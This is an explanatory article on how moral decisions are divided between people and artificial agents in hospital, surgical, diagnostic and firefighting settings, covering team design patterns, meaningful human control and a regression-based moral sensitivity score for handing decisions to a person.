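# Human oversight of machine moral decisions: sensitivity, explanation and override

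## Moral decisions made by a person and a machine together

Artificial agents, meaning artificial systems that do part of a team's work, now help to sort patients, steer vehicles and watch public spaces from drones. Decisions in this work can harm people or be unfair to them. Researchers who study human oversight examine how to divide such decisions between the agent and the person who works with it.

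Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, describe a hospital with too few beds during a pandemic, where an agent assigns each new patient to intensive care, a general ward or treatment at home. When two patients need intensive care and only one bed remains, the agent recognises that this is a moral choice it cannot settle. It leaves the doctor to assign both patients and goes on assigning the others. If a third patient needs intensive care before a bed comes free, the doctor assigns that patient too.

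Human oversight in this story involves three separate tasks. Someone has to notice that the last bed is different from the beds before it. Someone has to explain to a doctor who was busy elsewhere who the two patients are and why the agent did not choose between them. And someone has to be able to stop or change what the agent does. In this arrangement, the doctor can at any time take over a patient whom the agent meant to assign by itself.

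Sensitivity, explanation and override can each fail while the others work. An agent that does not notice a moral decision will fill the bed by its ordinary rules, and so make that decision by default. If the explanation is poor, the doctor cannot tell a sensible division of the work from a mistaken one. A doctor who has no time to step in gains little from good warnings and explanations. Stopping can also harm patients. In the simulation that van der Waa and colleagues built around this case, patients who wait for a decision receive no care and get worse.

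### Moral decisions and the work around them

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, define a moral decision as one with a moral dimension, which can therefore be right, wrong or something in between. In practice, people's welfare, rights or values are at stake. Almost every hospital decision affects someone's welfare, so the definition needs a threshold. The paper calls a situation morally sensitive when its moral dimensions matter enough to justify more careful deliberation than an ordinary decision gets. Where to set that threshold is itself a judgement. Sending home a patient with mild symptoms affects the patient's welfare, but a medical guideline may be enough to settle the matter while beds are plentiful. If two patients meet the guideline's criteria equally and only one bed is free, the guideline can't determine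 who should get it.

The 2020 paper describes two other cases that show how varied moral decisions are. A surgical robot may reach a point where continuing a brain operation risks brain damage and stopping it greatly shortens the patient's life expectancy. A surveillance drone intrudes on someone's privacy if it profiles them in a public place, but may leave others less safe if it doesn't. The time available also differs, since a bleeding vessel needs a decision at once, while a person can take time to decide where to patrol on a quiet day.

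The team's direct work, which includes sensing, deciding and acting, brings it closer to its goal. Its supporting work, which the 2020 paper calls indirect work, makes the team better at reaching the goal but does not itself bring the team closer. The hospital case includes, or could include, all of the following kinds of work.

| Supporting work | What it consists of | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
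| Standby | Being ready to step in on request, perhaps while doing something else | The doctor treats other patients until the agent calls |
| Supervision | Watching someone else's work for events that require intervention | The doctor follows the agent's assignments on a screen |
| Handover | Transferring a task with the information needed to continue it | The agent passes on both patients, their condition and the number of free beds |
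| Moral supervision | Watching ongoing work for decisions that are moral ones | The agent, or the doctor, notices what is at stake in the last bed |
| Explaining the moral context | Telling whoever decides which values are involved and how | The agent reports that either choice denies intensive care to someone who needs it |
| Value elicitation | Asking people about their moral values in order to build the answers into an agent | Before the shift, the doctor states whether a patient's age should affect priority |

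Checking every assignment as the machine makes it takes so much of a doctor's attention that the machine relieves them of very little. A doctor on standby is relieved of much more work but knows less about the situation when called in. Most choices about how to organise such a team depend on this trade-off.

### What agents can contribute

The 2020 paper by van der Waa and colleagues sorts agents by moral competence, which limits how much of the moral work they can take on. An agent with no moral competence does only work that involves no moral decisions, and the paper placed most AI systems of the time in this class. A partial moral agent can support moral supervision or moral decisions but cannot do both alone. A full moral agent could notice and make moral decisions without help.

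The agent in the hospital case is a partial moral agent. It has what the 2021 study calls a limited model of moral values, which is enough to recognise when values apply. A complete model would also determine how they apply. The agent can detect that a life depends on the last bed, but it cannot work out whose life should come first.

A partial moral agent can be a very simple program. The one in the 2021 simulation computed a priority score for each patient, mostly from the severity of symptoms, and passed the decision to the person when two patients had the same score and one bed was free. Its moral supervision was just this rule about ties, which works for the case it was written for but will never prompt anyone to consider whether the score should take account of a patient's age or profession.

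Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since made the class of partial moral agents much larger. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reused a set of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Three large models wrote open-ended analyses that scored between 68 and 72 per cent against these lists. When the models were given the philosophers' task of writing the lists, they captured between 84 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests had underrated the models.

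It is unclear how much this measures. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86 per cent, which was more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three large models. Yet LLaMA's open-ended analyses were far weaker. A long list of standard considerations can match much of a philosopher's list even if its writer cannot reason well about the items. Zhu and Lazar claim only partial support for the further ability to recommend a reasonable action.

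It is also easier to notice what matters in a tidy written dilemma than in the middle of a shift. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which irrelevant, non-moral material surrounded the moral features of a case. The eight models listed a significantly different number of features when this material was present, but the overall assessment was optimistic. However, Zhu and Lazar cite work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. On present evidence, good language models can do much of a partial moral agent's work on written material, but this does not show that they are full moral agents.

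### Why the decision goes to a team

Researchers give two reasons for keeping a person involved, and the reasons are independent of each other.

One reason for people and machines to make moral decisions together is doubt that anyone can build a full moral agent. In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues thought one unlikely to be built in the short term, "if ever". Designers who start from an ethical theory must agree on one, although cultures and individuals differ, and then state it concretely enough to apply but flexibly enough to cover situations nobody foresaw. An agent can instead learn values from people's behaviour or their answers to dilemmas, but its designers must then obtain those values accurately and build them in faithfully, and the values may later change. Results with language models weaken this doubt considerably, because recognising moral considerations was a large part of the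 problem in 2020 and much of that part now looks tractable.

The other reason is accountability, and better models would not remove it. Van der Waa and colleagues point out in the 2021 study that artificial agents have no legal position, so a human has to answer for any violation of moral or professional standards by the team. Even if an agent chose between the two patients as wisely as the best doctor, the family of the patient it did not choose would have nobody to question. Some philosophers would add that such an agent lacks more than legal standing. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it, however appropriate their output.

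The agent is used because one person cannot follow every patient or drone and make every decision alone. Researchers are therefore interested in teams where the agent does most of the direct work and the person keeps control of the moral part. Descriptions of who does what in such a team, and when tasks pass from one to the other, are called team designs.

### Meaningful human control

The person is supposed to keep what is known as meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the promise but found it too vague, because someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and the group did not consider that enough control. It asked for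 human control over each individual attack. Under its proposal, the operator must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a positive human action must start the attack; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Governments have still not agreed on a rule for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, a UN conference failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, but did not decide its legal force. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

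Engineers needed to know what "meaningful human control" required of a design. The most influential answer comes from two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may only press a button whenever a light goes on, or may have real power over the machine but misjudge what it can do. They adapt a philosophical theory of moral responsibility to propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

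**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails a similar test, because it relied on the wrong feature even when its answers were right. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the facts were different. A hospital system that tracks the right reasons would change its assignment if a patient's condition worsened, but not if the patient turned out to be married.

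**Tracing.** The system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains that a safety driver in an automated car meets this condition only if the driver's training and the car's design make it possible to act on that responsibility.

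One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Together they have all the required understanding, but the system is still not under meaningful human control. The hospital could have the same problem if only the engineer knew that the agent's moral supervision was a rule about ties, while the doctor expected to answer for the deaths and believed that the agent would flag every moral question.

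"System" in both conditions covers the people and their rules and institutions as well as the machine. The theory therefore suits research on teams, because an agent with no moral competence can belong to a system that tracks moral reasons, as long as the person notices the moral decisions and can act on them. Instructions and limits set before the work starts can also count as control, which is called prior control. Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, and is culpable for that reason.

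The conditions leave open whose reasons a system should track when the people concerned disagree. Kozlovski raises the harder problem that the relevant reasons may not favour any one option, even after someone has weighed them all. The last bed may be such a case. If two patients have equal claims to it, a system can respond to every relevant reason and still have no ground for choosing between them. Handing the choice to a doctor does not provide a ground either, though it does mean that someone can answer for the choice. The conditions also barely address time, which is central to a NATO research group's account. As van der Waa and colleagues summarise it, people must be able to make informed choices early enough to influence what the system does.

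The idea of meaningful human control has spread from weapons to many other fields. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists applications to automated vehicles, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and content moderation, and adds its own application to hiring. It also reports the complaint that the concept is ill-defined and gives designers no concrete guidance. The complaint has some force in medicine. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a literature review, found tracing in 17 of its sources and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) extends both conditions to AI agents that carry out delegated tasks, and finds them harder to meet there than anticipated in the original theory.

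Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, applies the principle to drone swarms in disaster response and describes how it can weaken in practice. An organisation turns the principle into logs, checklists and formal authorisations, which reach the operator as prompts on a dashboard. The operator may then remain formally responsible but lose any practical chance to interrupt the system or interpret the situation differently.

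## Four ways to divide a moral decision

The idea of a reusable design comes from architecture. In the 1970s Christopher Alexander noticed that architects facing the same problem usually arrived at similar solutions, and proposed recording what those solutions had in common. Upstairs bathrooms differ from house to house, for example, but they all need adequate support, piping and safe electrics. In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues applied this idea to moral decisions, describing four team designs that range from the person making every moral decision to the agent making them all. They numbered the designs but reused the numbers for different designs in 2021, so the table uses names instead.

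| Design | Ordinary work | Watching for moral decisions | Who starts the change of tasks | Who makes the moral decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Agent | Person, who also follows the ordinary work | Person | Person |
| Explained | Agent | Person | Person | Person, after the agent explains the moral context |
| Joint | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person and agent together |
| Autonomous | Agent | Agent | Nobody, because tasks do not change hands during the work | Agent, using values elicited from people beforehand |

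Van der Waa and colleagues also draw each design like a comic strip. In each frame, the person and the agent hold up blocks that stand for their tasks, and they hold up the same block if they share a task. Red blocks are moral tasks and blue blocks are other tasks. Solid blocks are direct work and patterned blocks are supporting work. An arrow leads to the next frame when tasks pass between them, and a dashed arrow shows who starts the change. The person and the agent each have a full heart, a partial heart or none, depending on their moral competence.

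Van Stijn (2021), in *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, uses the example of a robotic guide dog to show what a drawing can reveal. The dog is leading a blind man, Jason, to a doctor's appointment. They should turn right at a junction, but someone cries for help from the left. If the only blocks in the drawing are "guide" and "follow", the team may walk on, because nobody has the task of noticing anything else. If Jason also has a red block for noticing anything unusual, he can stop the dog and decide whether to change the route. If the dog has that block too, it can raise the alarm and then help Jason judge how urgent the cry is compared with his appointment.

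### The person decides alone

One case in the 2020 paper involves a surgical robot with more autonomy than any in use at the time. During an operation, a complication threatens the patient's welfare. The robot could repair it, but the repair might reduce the patient's quality of life so much that it conflicts with what the patient had said they wanted. The decision therefore sets the patient's welfare against their autonomy. Van der Waa and colleagues work this case out in detail only for the explained design, but it is useful to follow it through all four designs.

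In the unaided design, the robot has no moral competence. The surgeon watches the operation for moral decisions and halts the robot to take over when one comes up. To handle this case well, the surgeon has to see the complication, remember the patient's wishes, realise that the repair conflicts with them, and stop the robot before the repair begins. The robot can't help with any of this because it treats the repair as just the next step of the operation.

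This design requires a person who can foresee moral decisions in time and understand what is at stake. The agent only has to be able to stop and resume its work at any time. Van der Waa and colleagues see two advantages: the agent needs no moral competence, and the person is responsible for every moral decision, including those the person misses.

The main weakness is the load on the person. A surgeon with too much to follow loses track of the situation, and one with too little to do becomes distracted or drowsy. In both cases the surgeon can miss a moral decision, which the agent then makes by default. The problem grows with the number of agents. Van der Waa and colleagues expect that an operator with too many surveillance drones to watch will let them profile people too often or too rarely. They also warn that the person may become an "ethical scapegoat" if an organisation applies the design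 wrongly. This warning qualifies the advantage they claim, since holding someone responsible for a missed decision is fair only if they had a real chance of noticing it.

### The person decides with the agent's explanation

The explained design reduces the person's workload by letting them stop following the ordinary work. They still watch for moral decisions and take over when one arises, but they know less about the situation by then, so the agent has to explain the moral context. This design needs a partial moral agent, because an agent with no moral competence couldn't choose what to explain.

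In the surgical case, the surgeon notices the complication and interrupts the robot so that the complication can be repaired. The robot repeats what the patient said about quality of life and explains how each option would affect it. The surgeon may still choose the repair, but knowing about the conflict instead of acting on instinct.

This design has the same requirements as the unaided design, plus an adequate explanation. The person remains responsible and is less likely to be overloaded. However, someone who only watches for moral decisions may have too little to do most of the time, and may then miss the ones that come. Van der Waa and colleagues also admit that watching for moral decisions could be as tiring as following everything, which would remove much of the benefit.

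The explanation can also bias the person. If the robot describes the loss of quality of life at length and barely mentions the danger of leaving the complication untreated, the surgeon may end up making the robot's choice. Van der Waa and colleagues fear that this could produce a responsibility gap, in which nobody can properly answer for the decision. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that after a harmful mistake with an unclear cause, people take more responsibility if their teammate was an AI than if it was another human. Even if this is right, it would not close the gap, because a surgeon can feel fully responsible for a decision that the robot's explanation largely shaped.

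The order of events is also a problem, because the agent explains the moral context only after the person interrupts it, but the person is supposed to interrupt because they have noticed a moral decision. In the surgical case, the surgeon interrupts for a medical reason and learns about the moral conflict from the robot. The robot therefore notices the conflict, although this design gives that job to the surgeon. If the surgeon had not interrupted, the robot would have had the patient's wishes on record but would not have been required to warn anyone about the conflict.

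### Agent and person decide together

In the joint design, the agent is responsible for alerting the human. The surgeon is on standby and can do unrelated work. The robot operates alone until it faces a decision that could affect the patient's life or quality of life in an unexpected way. It then calls the surgeon, hands over the operation and explains why the decision is a moral one. The surgeon takes part by remote control and receives a feed of information and the robot's reasoning.

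Deciding "together" could mean, for example, that the agent uses its model of moral values to rule out some options, or that it suggests options similar to ones that turned out well in the past. In the surgical case, the robot could block any repair that conflicts with the patient's stated wishes. This protects the patient if the robot has interpreted those wishes correctly. But if the patient had a different condition in mind, the robot has removed the option the surgeon most needs to consider.

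In this design, both the person and the agent must understand the moral implications. The explanation has to be good enough for someone who was not watching, and the agent must also support the decision. The person no longer has to watch anything but still takes part in every moral decision the agent recognises. Van der Waa and colleagues consider it an advantage that the agent never makes a moral decision by itself.

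That advantage depends on the agent noticing every moral decision. If the robot doesn't recognise the conflict, it will carry out the repair without telling the surgeon. Van der Waa and colleagues say that the person cannot intervene in the agent's work in this design, and they no longer list the ability to halt at any time among the requirements. The person also relies on the agent for almost everything except the final choice, which could widen the responsibility gap. The handover takes time too, so a surgeon called in from other work may still be reading the explanation when the complication becomes irreversible.

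### The agent decides alone

In the autonomous design, the agent never hands a decision to a human, so there is no risk of a late handover. Once value elicitation is complete, the agent is a full moral agent. It does the ordinary work, notices the moral decisions and makes them. The surgeon starts the robot and has no further part in the operation. Whether the robot carries out the repair depends on how its model weighs a patient's welfare against a patient's autonomy, so it matters a great deal whether the model was given the surgeon's values or the patient's.

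Someone must elicit values adequately, and the agent's model must represent them faithfully. The agent must also notice moral decisions in time and understand their implications. The advantages are that nobody has to be available during the work and that people can trace each moral decision back to a controlled elicitation process. Tracing is useful only if the elicitation was sound. Someone also has to repeat the elicitation as values change, and it is hard to know when to do so. The design also depends on a full moral agent, which van der Waa and colleagues doubted anyone could soon build.

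Value elicitation can also be part of the other designs, because a partial moral agent needs some model of values too. Designers can elicit values in several ways, such as asking people to make forced choices between options and fitting a statistical model to the answers.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the 2020 paper, appears to exclude the autonomous design altogether. It holds that people must make all moral decisions and that machines may only carry out decisions people have already made. A guided torpedo passes this test because someone chose the target before launch. It is less clear whether an unmanned vessel passes if it is instructed to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat. The paper concedes that there is no sharp boundary and that experts have to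 judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its instructions. By this standard, a surgical robot could follow a patient's instruction never to perform one particular repair, but a robot instructed to respect the patient's wishes about quality of life would have to make the moral decision itself.

### The three designs of 2021

For their simulated hospital, van der Waa and colleagues used three designs that only partly match the four from 2020.

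In **decision support**, the person makes every decision, ordinary or moral, and the agent gives advice that it has learned from other people's decisions. The person has more work than in the unaided design, where the agent does the ordinary work. The agent needs no model of moral values, but its advice can still have moral content because the people it learned from made moral decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend decision support when people need to feel fully in control and nobody can build a model of moral values, but not when decisions are needed faster than a human can make them. They list unnoticed bias among its weaknesses, and expect that people under time pressure may ignore the agent's explanations.

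**Dynamic task allocation**, the arrangement in the case of the last hospital bed, is closest to the joint design, but the person makes the moral decisions alone and can change the allocation at any time instead of waiting for a call. Being able to change it at any time fixes a serious weakness of the joint design, in which the person cannot correct an agent that has failed to notice a moral decision. A surgeon who saw that the robot had kept the repair for itself could reassign that decision. But the surgeon would have to review the robot's allocations to see this, which takes time. Van der Waa and colleagues recognise that people might feel in control because they can change the allocation, yet lack the time to do it accurately.

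**Supervised autonomy** adds a human observer to the autonomous design. The agent still makes all the decisions using elicited values, and the observer can ask for explanations. The supervisor cannot step in, and supervision only helps to improve the value elicitation that follows each task. The surgeon could watch the robot make a repair the patient didn't want and be unable to prevent it, though the next patient might benefit. Van der Waa and colleagues intend this design for work in which people are too slow, such as missile defence, or communication is unreliable, such as underground search and rescue. They expect supervisors to feel uncomfortable and to be unable to follow every decision.

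The 2021 designs do not replace the earlier ones. For example, none of the 2021 designs has a person on standby or has a person and an agent make a moral decision together.

### Objections to the approach

Designers can put one team design inside another or link several in sequence, so the number of possible designs grows very quickly. Even with only three tasks (ordinary work, watching for moral decisions, and making them), there are 27 ways to divide the work if each task can go to the person, the agent or both. That count leaves out the choice of who starts a handover.

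Van der Waa and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest two ways to deal with it. Researchers can begin with all the combinations and discard those ruled out by scientific theory, current technology or tests in different scenarios. This is systematic, but somebody still has to choose the elements to combine. They can also solve a problem in one setting, generalise the solution and test it in others. This keeps the research tied to real needs but may overlook better designs.

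Most of the designs in TU Delft's online catalogue, *Team Design Patterns*, seem to come from the problem-driven approach. The catalogue includes the four designs of 2020 and others for diabetes care and disaster response. The disaster-response researchers labelled each of their designs as either still in construction or grounded, for instance in an experiment. The four designs of 2020 would have counted as in construction, since van der Waa and colleagues offered them as illustrations and left their evaluation to future research.

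Another objection is that the designs oversimplify. Van der Waa and colleagues agree that a design can become so general that it loses its connection to any recurring problem. They see the same risk if researchers use designs only to structure discussions. They propose implementing and evaluating the designs in a variety of scenarios. The 2021 simulation was a start, but it covered three designs in a single task.

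Van der Waa and colleagues accept that their approach can't structure a debate with people who reject the idea that moral decisions belong to teams, because it assumes a team perspective. Such people might hold that a moral decision must belong to one accountable person, or that machines should have no part in it. The researchers add that their designs assign responsibility to people and agents but do not define it legally.

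Military practice gives the team perspective some support. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war, and they conclude that there is no single moral decision maker. This is good evidence that people often share moral decisions with each other, but it doesn't show that a machine should have a share. The four designs also don't specify how several people would divide the human part of the work.

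### What the designs leave out about people

Van Stijn objects that the notation can express very little about human cognition. A red block shows that the surgeon is watching for moral decisions, but not how much attention or memory this takes. Van Stijn's extension gives each design a list of human requirements, separate from those for the AI. It draws on a classification of the mental processes that technology can support: attention, memory, perception, decision-making and knowledge.

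The lists of requirements in *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, by van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues, make the differences between designs clearer. In the unaided design, the person needs enough working memory to supervise both the task and its moral side, and enough "moral attention" to recognise a morally sensitive situation. The joint design removes these requirements, but the person needs enough trust in the machine's ability to recognise such situations. Both designs require moral knowledge and knowledge of the field. The weakness of the lists is that they don't define "enough", so a hospital can't use them to work out how many operations one surgeon could supervise.

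Van Stijn developed the extension for a planned digital assistant for type 2 diabetes. The disease takes a different course in different ethnic groups, so a model that predicts diagnoses needs data on a patient's ethnic background. But if the training data contain too few patients from a minority, the predictions for that minority may be less accurate. Developers can reduce this bias, but doing so usually lowers overall accuracy. The moral decision is how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

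Three of the four designs apply here, with an AI developer as the person. In the unaided version, the developer monitors accuracy and fairness and steps in to change the model. In the joint version, the machine compares its accuracy across groups and alerts the developer when the difference exceeds a limit that people have set. In the autonomous version, the machine changes the model itself, after the developer specifies the goals and values it should follow.

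Van Stijn then breaks down the step in which developer and machine change the model together. The machine might only remind the developer of what people did in similar situations. It might learn from the developer's past choices and suggest a method, or simulate the effects of a method the developer is considering. In the version that gives the machine most responsibility, it decides that a change is needed, for example because diagnoses are over 10 per cent less accurate for one group. It then simulates all the methods it has and recommends one, and the developer reviews the recommendation before choosing. The 2020 drawing would show all of these joint decisions the same way, as two figures under one block, although the developer does far more of the moral thinking in some than in others.

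The assistant also needs patients' consent to share their data, and van Stijn describes six designs for this. In the most familiar one, a health professional explains the terms in person and the patient accepts or refuses them as a whole. Two others do this remotely, and one of these checks that the patient has understood, for example with a short quiz. The remaining three let patients choose which data go to whom. One of these offers more or fewer choices depending on how much the patient wants to decide, and another learns from earlier choices and suggests a rule when a new kind of request arises. The patient makes or shares the moral decision in all six designs, but in the surgical case the patient's wishes matter only if the surgeon or the robot takes them into account.

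Van Stijn tested some of the designs in a survey of 20 researchers at TNO, the Dutch research organisation where much of this work began. They rated the unaided and joint designs for reducing bias, as well as two of the more detailed versions. Most found the designs understandable, whatever their field, and thought they could apply to other systems. The most common answer on whether the designs would lead to appropriate moral decisions was neutral, and many said this would depend on the implementation. Only five people went on to the optional part about consent, too few for van Stijn to analyse their ratings.

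The written comments were more critical. Several respondents found the arrows inconsistent or could not tell in what order tasks happened, which casts doubt on van Stijn and colleagues' claim that the notation describes solutions unambiguously. Others wanted to know how the machine would present information to the developer. Several objected to leaving such decisions to a single developer and wanted to involve medical experts, legislators or the developer's organisation. An expert in law and ethics had too many objections to complete the survey and gave an interview instead. The expert thought design should start from legal requirements, such as the European Union's data protection rules, and leave only the remaining moral questions to the design team.

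## Moral sensitivity: noticing that a decision is a moral one

In all four designs of 2020, either the person or the agent watches for moral decisions, and the design fails if the watcher does not notice one. The watcher needs what psychologists call moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation calls for a moral decision and to recognize which of its features matter morally. It is possible to do one without the other. A doctor may feel that something is wrong with an assignment but be unable to say what it is. An agent may list everything at stake in a case when asked, yet never raise the matter during its ordinary work.

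### Noticing and judging

The psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components: sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. Sensitivity is awareness of how one's actions affect other people and of the different responses one could make. Judgment is working out which of those responses is right. Narvaez (2017) treats the two as separate skills. People with expert sensitivity read a moral situation quickly and accurately and see what part they might play in it, while people with expert judgment have many tools for solving complex problems. Having one skill does not guarantee the other, and students' scores on tests of the four components correlate only weakly.

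Sternberg, in *Cognitive Model of Ethical Reasoning*, describes eight steps to acting ethically. The first three come before any reasoning about right and wrong. A person must recognise that there is an event to react to, define it as having an ethical dimension, and decide that this dimension is significant. The person must then take responsibility for finding a solution, work out which abstract rules might apply, decide what those rules imply in this case, act on the answer despite any pressure not to, and deal with the repercussions. Sternberg thinks that someone who omits any step will probably act unethically.

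In ASCD's *Ethics from thought to action*, Sternberg describes telling his leadership students a story in which he was reimbursed twice. He suspects that some of them saw nothing in it to react to. Better ethical principles would not have helped those students, because they never reached the point of applying any.

The eight steps also show where a team can divide the work. In the simulated hospital, the agent's rule about ties covers the first three steps with a single test, and the doctor takes over at the fourth.

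### Misses and false alarms

An agent that watches for moral decisions can miss one, or it can raise a false alarm and call the person to an ordinary decision.

When the agent misses a moral decision, it makes that decision without telling anyone, although nobody chose to leave it to a machine. The result may be good, but no person has considered it. A false alarm takes the doctor away from another patient to read a case that the guideline already settles, while other people wait. Frequent false alarms also add to the doctor's workload.

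False alarms are much easier to notice than misses. Every false alarm reaches someone who can complain, whereas a miss looks like a routine decision until someone reviews the records. A hospital that adjusts its agent in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it less sensitive, even if the misses do more harm.

A simple rule can balance the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a decision is a moral one that needs a person, *C* the extra harm to expect if the agent makes such a decision alone, and *I* the cost of interrupting the person. The agent should hand the decision over when

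*p* × *C* > *I*

In other words, the agent should hand over when *p* is greater than *I*/*C*. If a hospital considers a miss 50 times as bad as an interruption, the agent should call the doctor whenever the probability is above 2 per cent. Near that threshold, about 49 calls in 50 will be false alarms, but by the hospital's valuation the calls are still worth making.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the agent is fairly accurate, because moral decisions are rare. Suppose that 4 of the 200 assignments in a shift are moral decisions, and that the agent notices 90 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. It will call the doctor about 23 times per shift, and about 20 of those calls will be false alarms. It will still miss a moral decision every two or three shifts.

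The quantities in this rule are hard to determine. The harm of a miss depends on how much better the person would have decided, and a doctor who arrives late or barely knows the case may do no better than the agent. The harm done by an interruption changes from minute to minute, so the same decision can justify a call on a quiet night but not during an emergency. Weighing a miss against an interruption is also a moral judgement, and someone has to make it before the work starts. People who believe that a human must answer for every choice between two lives will count a miss as harmful even when the agent chooses well.

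### A sensitivity score for firefighting

To apply any such rule, an agent needs a number to compare with a limit. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes agents that calculate one, which can be called a sensitivity score. The agents search a simulated burning office building for victims, in a task modelled on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its firefighting robot. Each time one of four kinds of decision comes up, the agent calculates a score to determine whether it or the person should decide.

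Expert firefighters identified the features of a fire that matter most, four for each kind of decision. Verhagen and colleagues then described two versions of each decision in a survey, and 54 people rated how morally sensitive each situation was, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). Respondents also said what changes would have altered their rating and how comfortable they would be with the robot making the decision. The researchers used the 1,153 data points to fit four linear regressions, which predict a rating by adding up a contribution from each feature. They dropped the duration of the fire because it did not significantly predict the ratings.

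| Decision | Features in the equation | Examples of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | People inside, minutes until collapse, whether the team has found the fire's source | About 1 at most with nobody inside; at least 5 with one person inside |
| Put out the fire first, or evacuate mildly injured people first | Number of people, speed of the smoke, whether the team has found the source | For one person, 0.29 with slow smoke and a known source; 4.24 with fast smoke and an unknown source |
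| Send firefighters in to find the source | People inside, minutes until collapse, temperature | With one person inside and 90 minutes left, 4.06 below the safety threshold, 5.54 close to it and 4.93 above it |
| Send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim | Minutes until collapse, temperature, distance from the victim to the source | 1.56 to 5.47 in the cases worked out below |

The scores for finding the source are highest when the temperature is close to the safety threshold. A likely reason is that the guidelines are clear when the building is plainly safe or plainly too hot, but leave doubt in between. If so, the raters were responding to how uncertain the right decision was as well as how much was at stake. That fits the idea that a morally sensitive situation deserves more careful deliberation than usual.

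For rescuing a critically injured victim, the equation is

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

Here *M* is the sensitivity score and *R* is the number of minutes until the building collapses. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is near the source of the fire and 0 if far from it. Each minute that passes adds 0.05 to the score. In a hot building with a distant victim, both *T* and *D* are 0, so with 60 minutes left the score is 6.47 − 3.00 = 3.47.

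| Minutes until collapse | Hot, distant victim | Hot, victim near the source | Cooler, distant victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | 2.99 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 4.47 | 3.99 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 5.47 | 4.99 | 3.56 |

Verhagen and colleagues gave two agents the same equations but different thresholds. The less autonomous agent hands a decision to the person when the score is above 3.5, and the more autonomous agent does so only above 5.0. When 60 minutes are left, both agents keep the decision about the distant victim in the hot building. With 40 minutes left, only the less autonomous agent hands it over, and with 20 minutes left, both do. The threshold greatly affected how often people had to decide. When 72 people later worked with both agents, the less autonomous agent handed over about 71 per cent of decisions and the more autonomous agent about 19 per cent.

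Small differences in the equation can also determine who decides. If the victim is near the source, the score with 20 minutes left is 4.99, so the more autonomous agent decides by itself whether to risk firefighters' lives. If the temperature is below the safety threshold, the score cannot rise above 4.56, so this agent will never hand over a rescue decision, however close the building is to collapse.

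### Where the thresholds come from

The two thresholds lie on either side of 4.2, a reference value that Verhagen and colleagues derived from the raters' comfort. The raters had scored their comfort with the robot making each decision from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). A further regression predicted that comfort would turn negative at a moral sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers treated this as the "appropriate" point for handing over, then chose 3.5 and 5.0 as convenient numbers about equally far from it.

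Verhagen and colleagues accept that the threshold is subjective, since no objective standard exists for when a person should take over, but they argue that basing it on human judgements is better than setting it arbitrarily. This is reasonable, but the raters' comfort does not measure the quantities in the handover rule, and people's comfort with a robot may not match how well it decides. The threshold also ignores what the person is doing, so the agent interrupts someone in the middle of another rescue as readily as someone with nothing to do. The predicted average turns negative at 4.2, so some raters were probably uncomfortable well below that value.

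The rescue equation also rests on fewer direct ratings than the total of 1,153 data points suggests. If all 54 raters had rated both versions of all four decisions, they would have produced 432 ratings. Most of the data points must therefore have come from their answers about what would have changed their minds. Both versions of the rescue decision described a building with 30 minutes left, so the effect of time, which moves the score by two points between 60 and 20 minutes, depends on what the raters imagined about longer and shorter periods.

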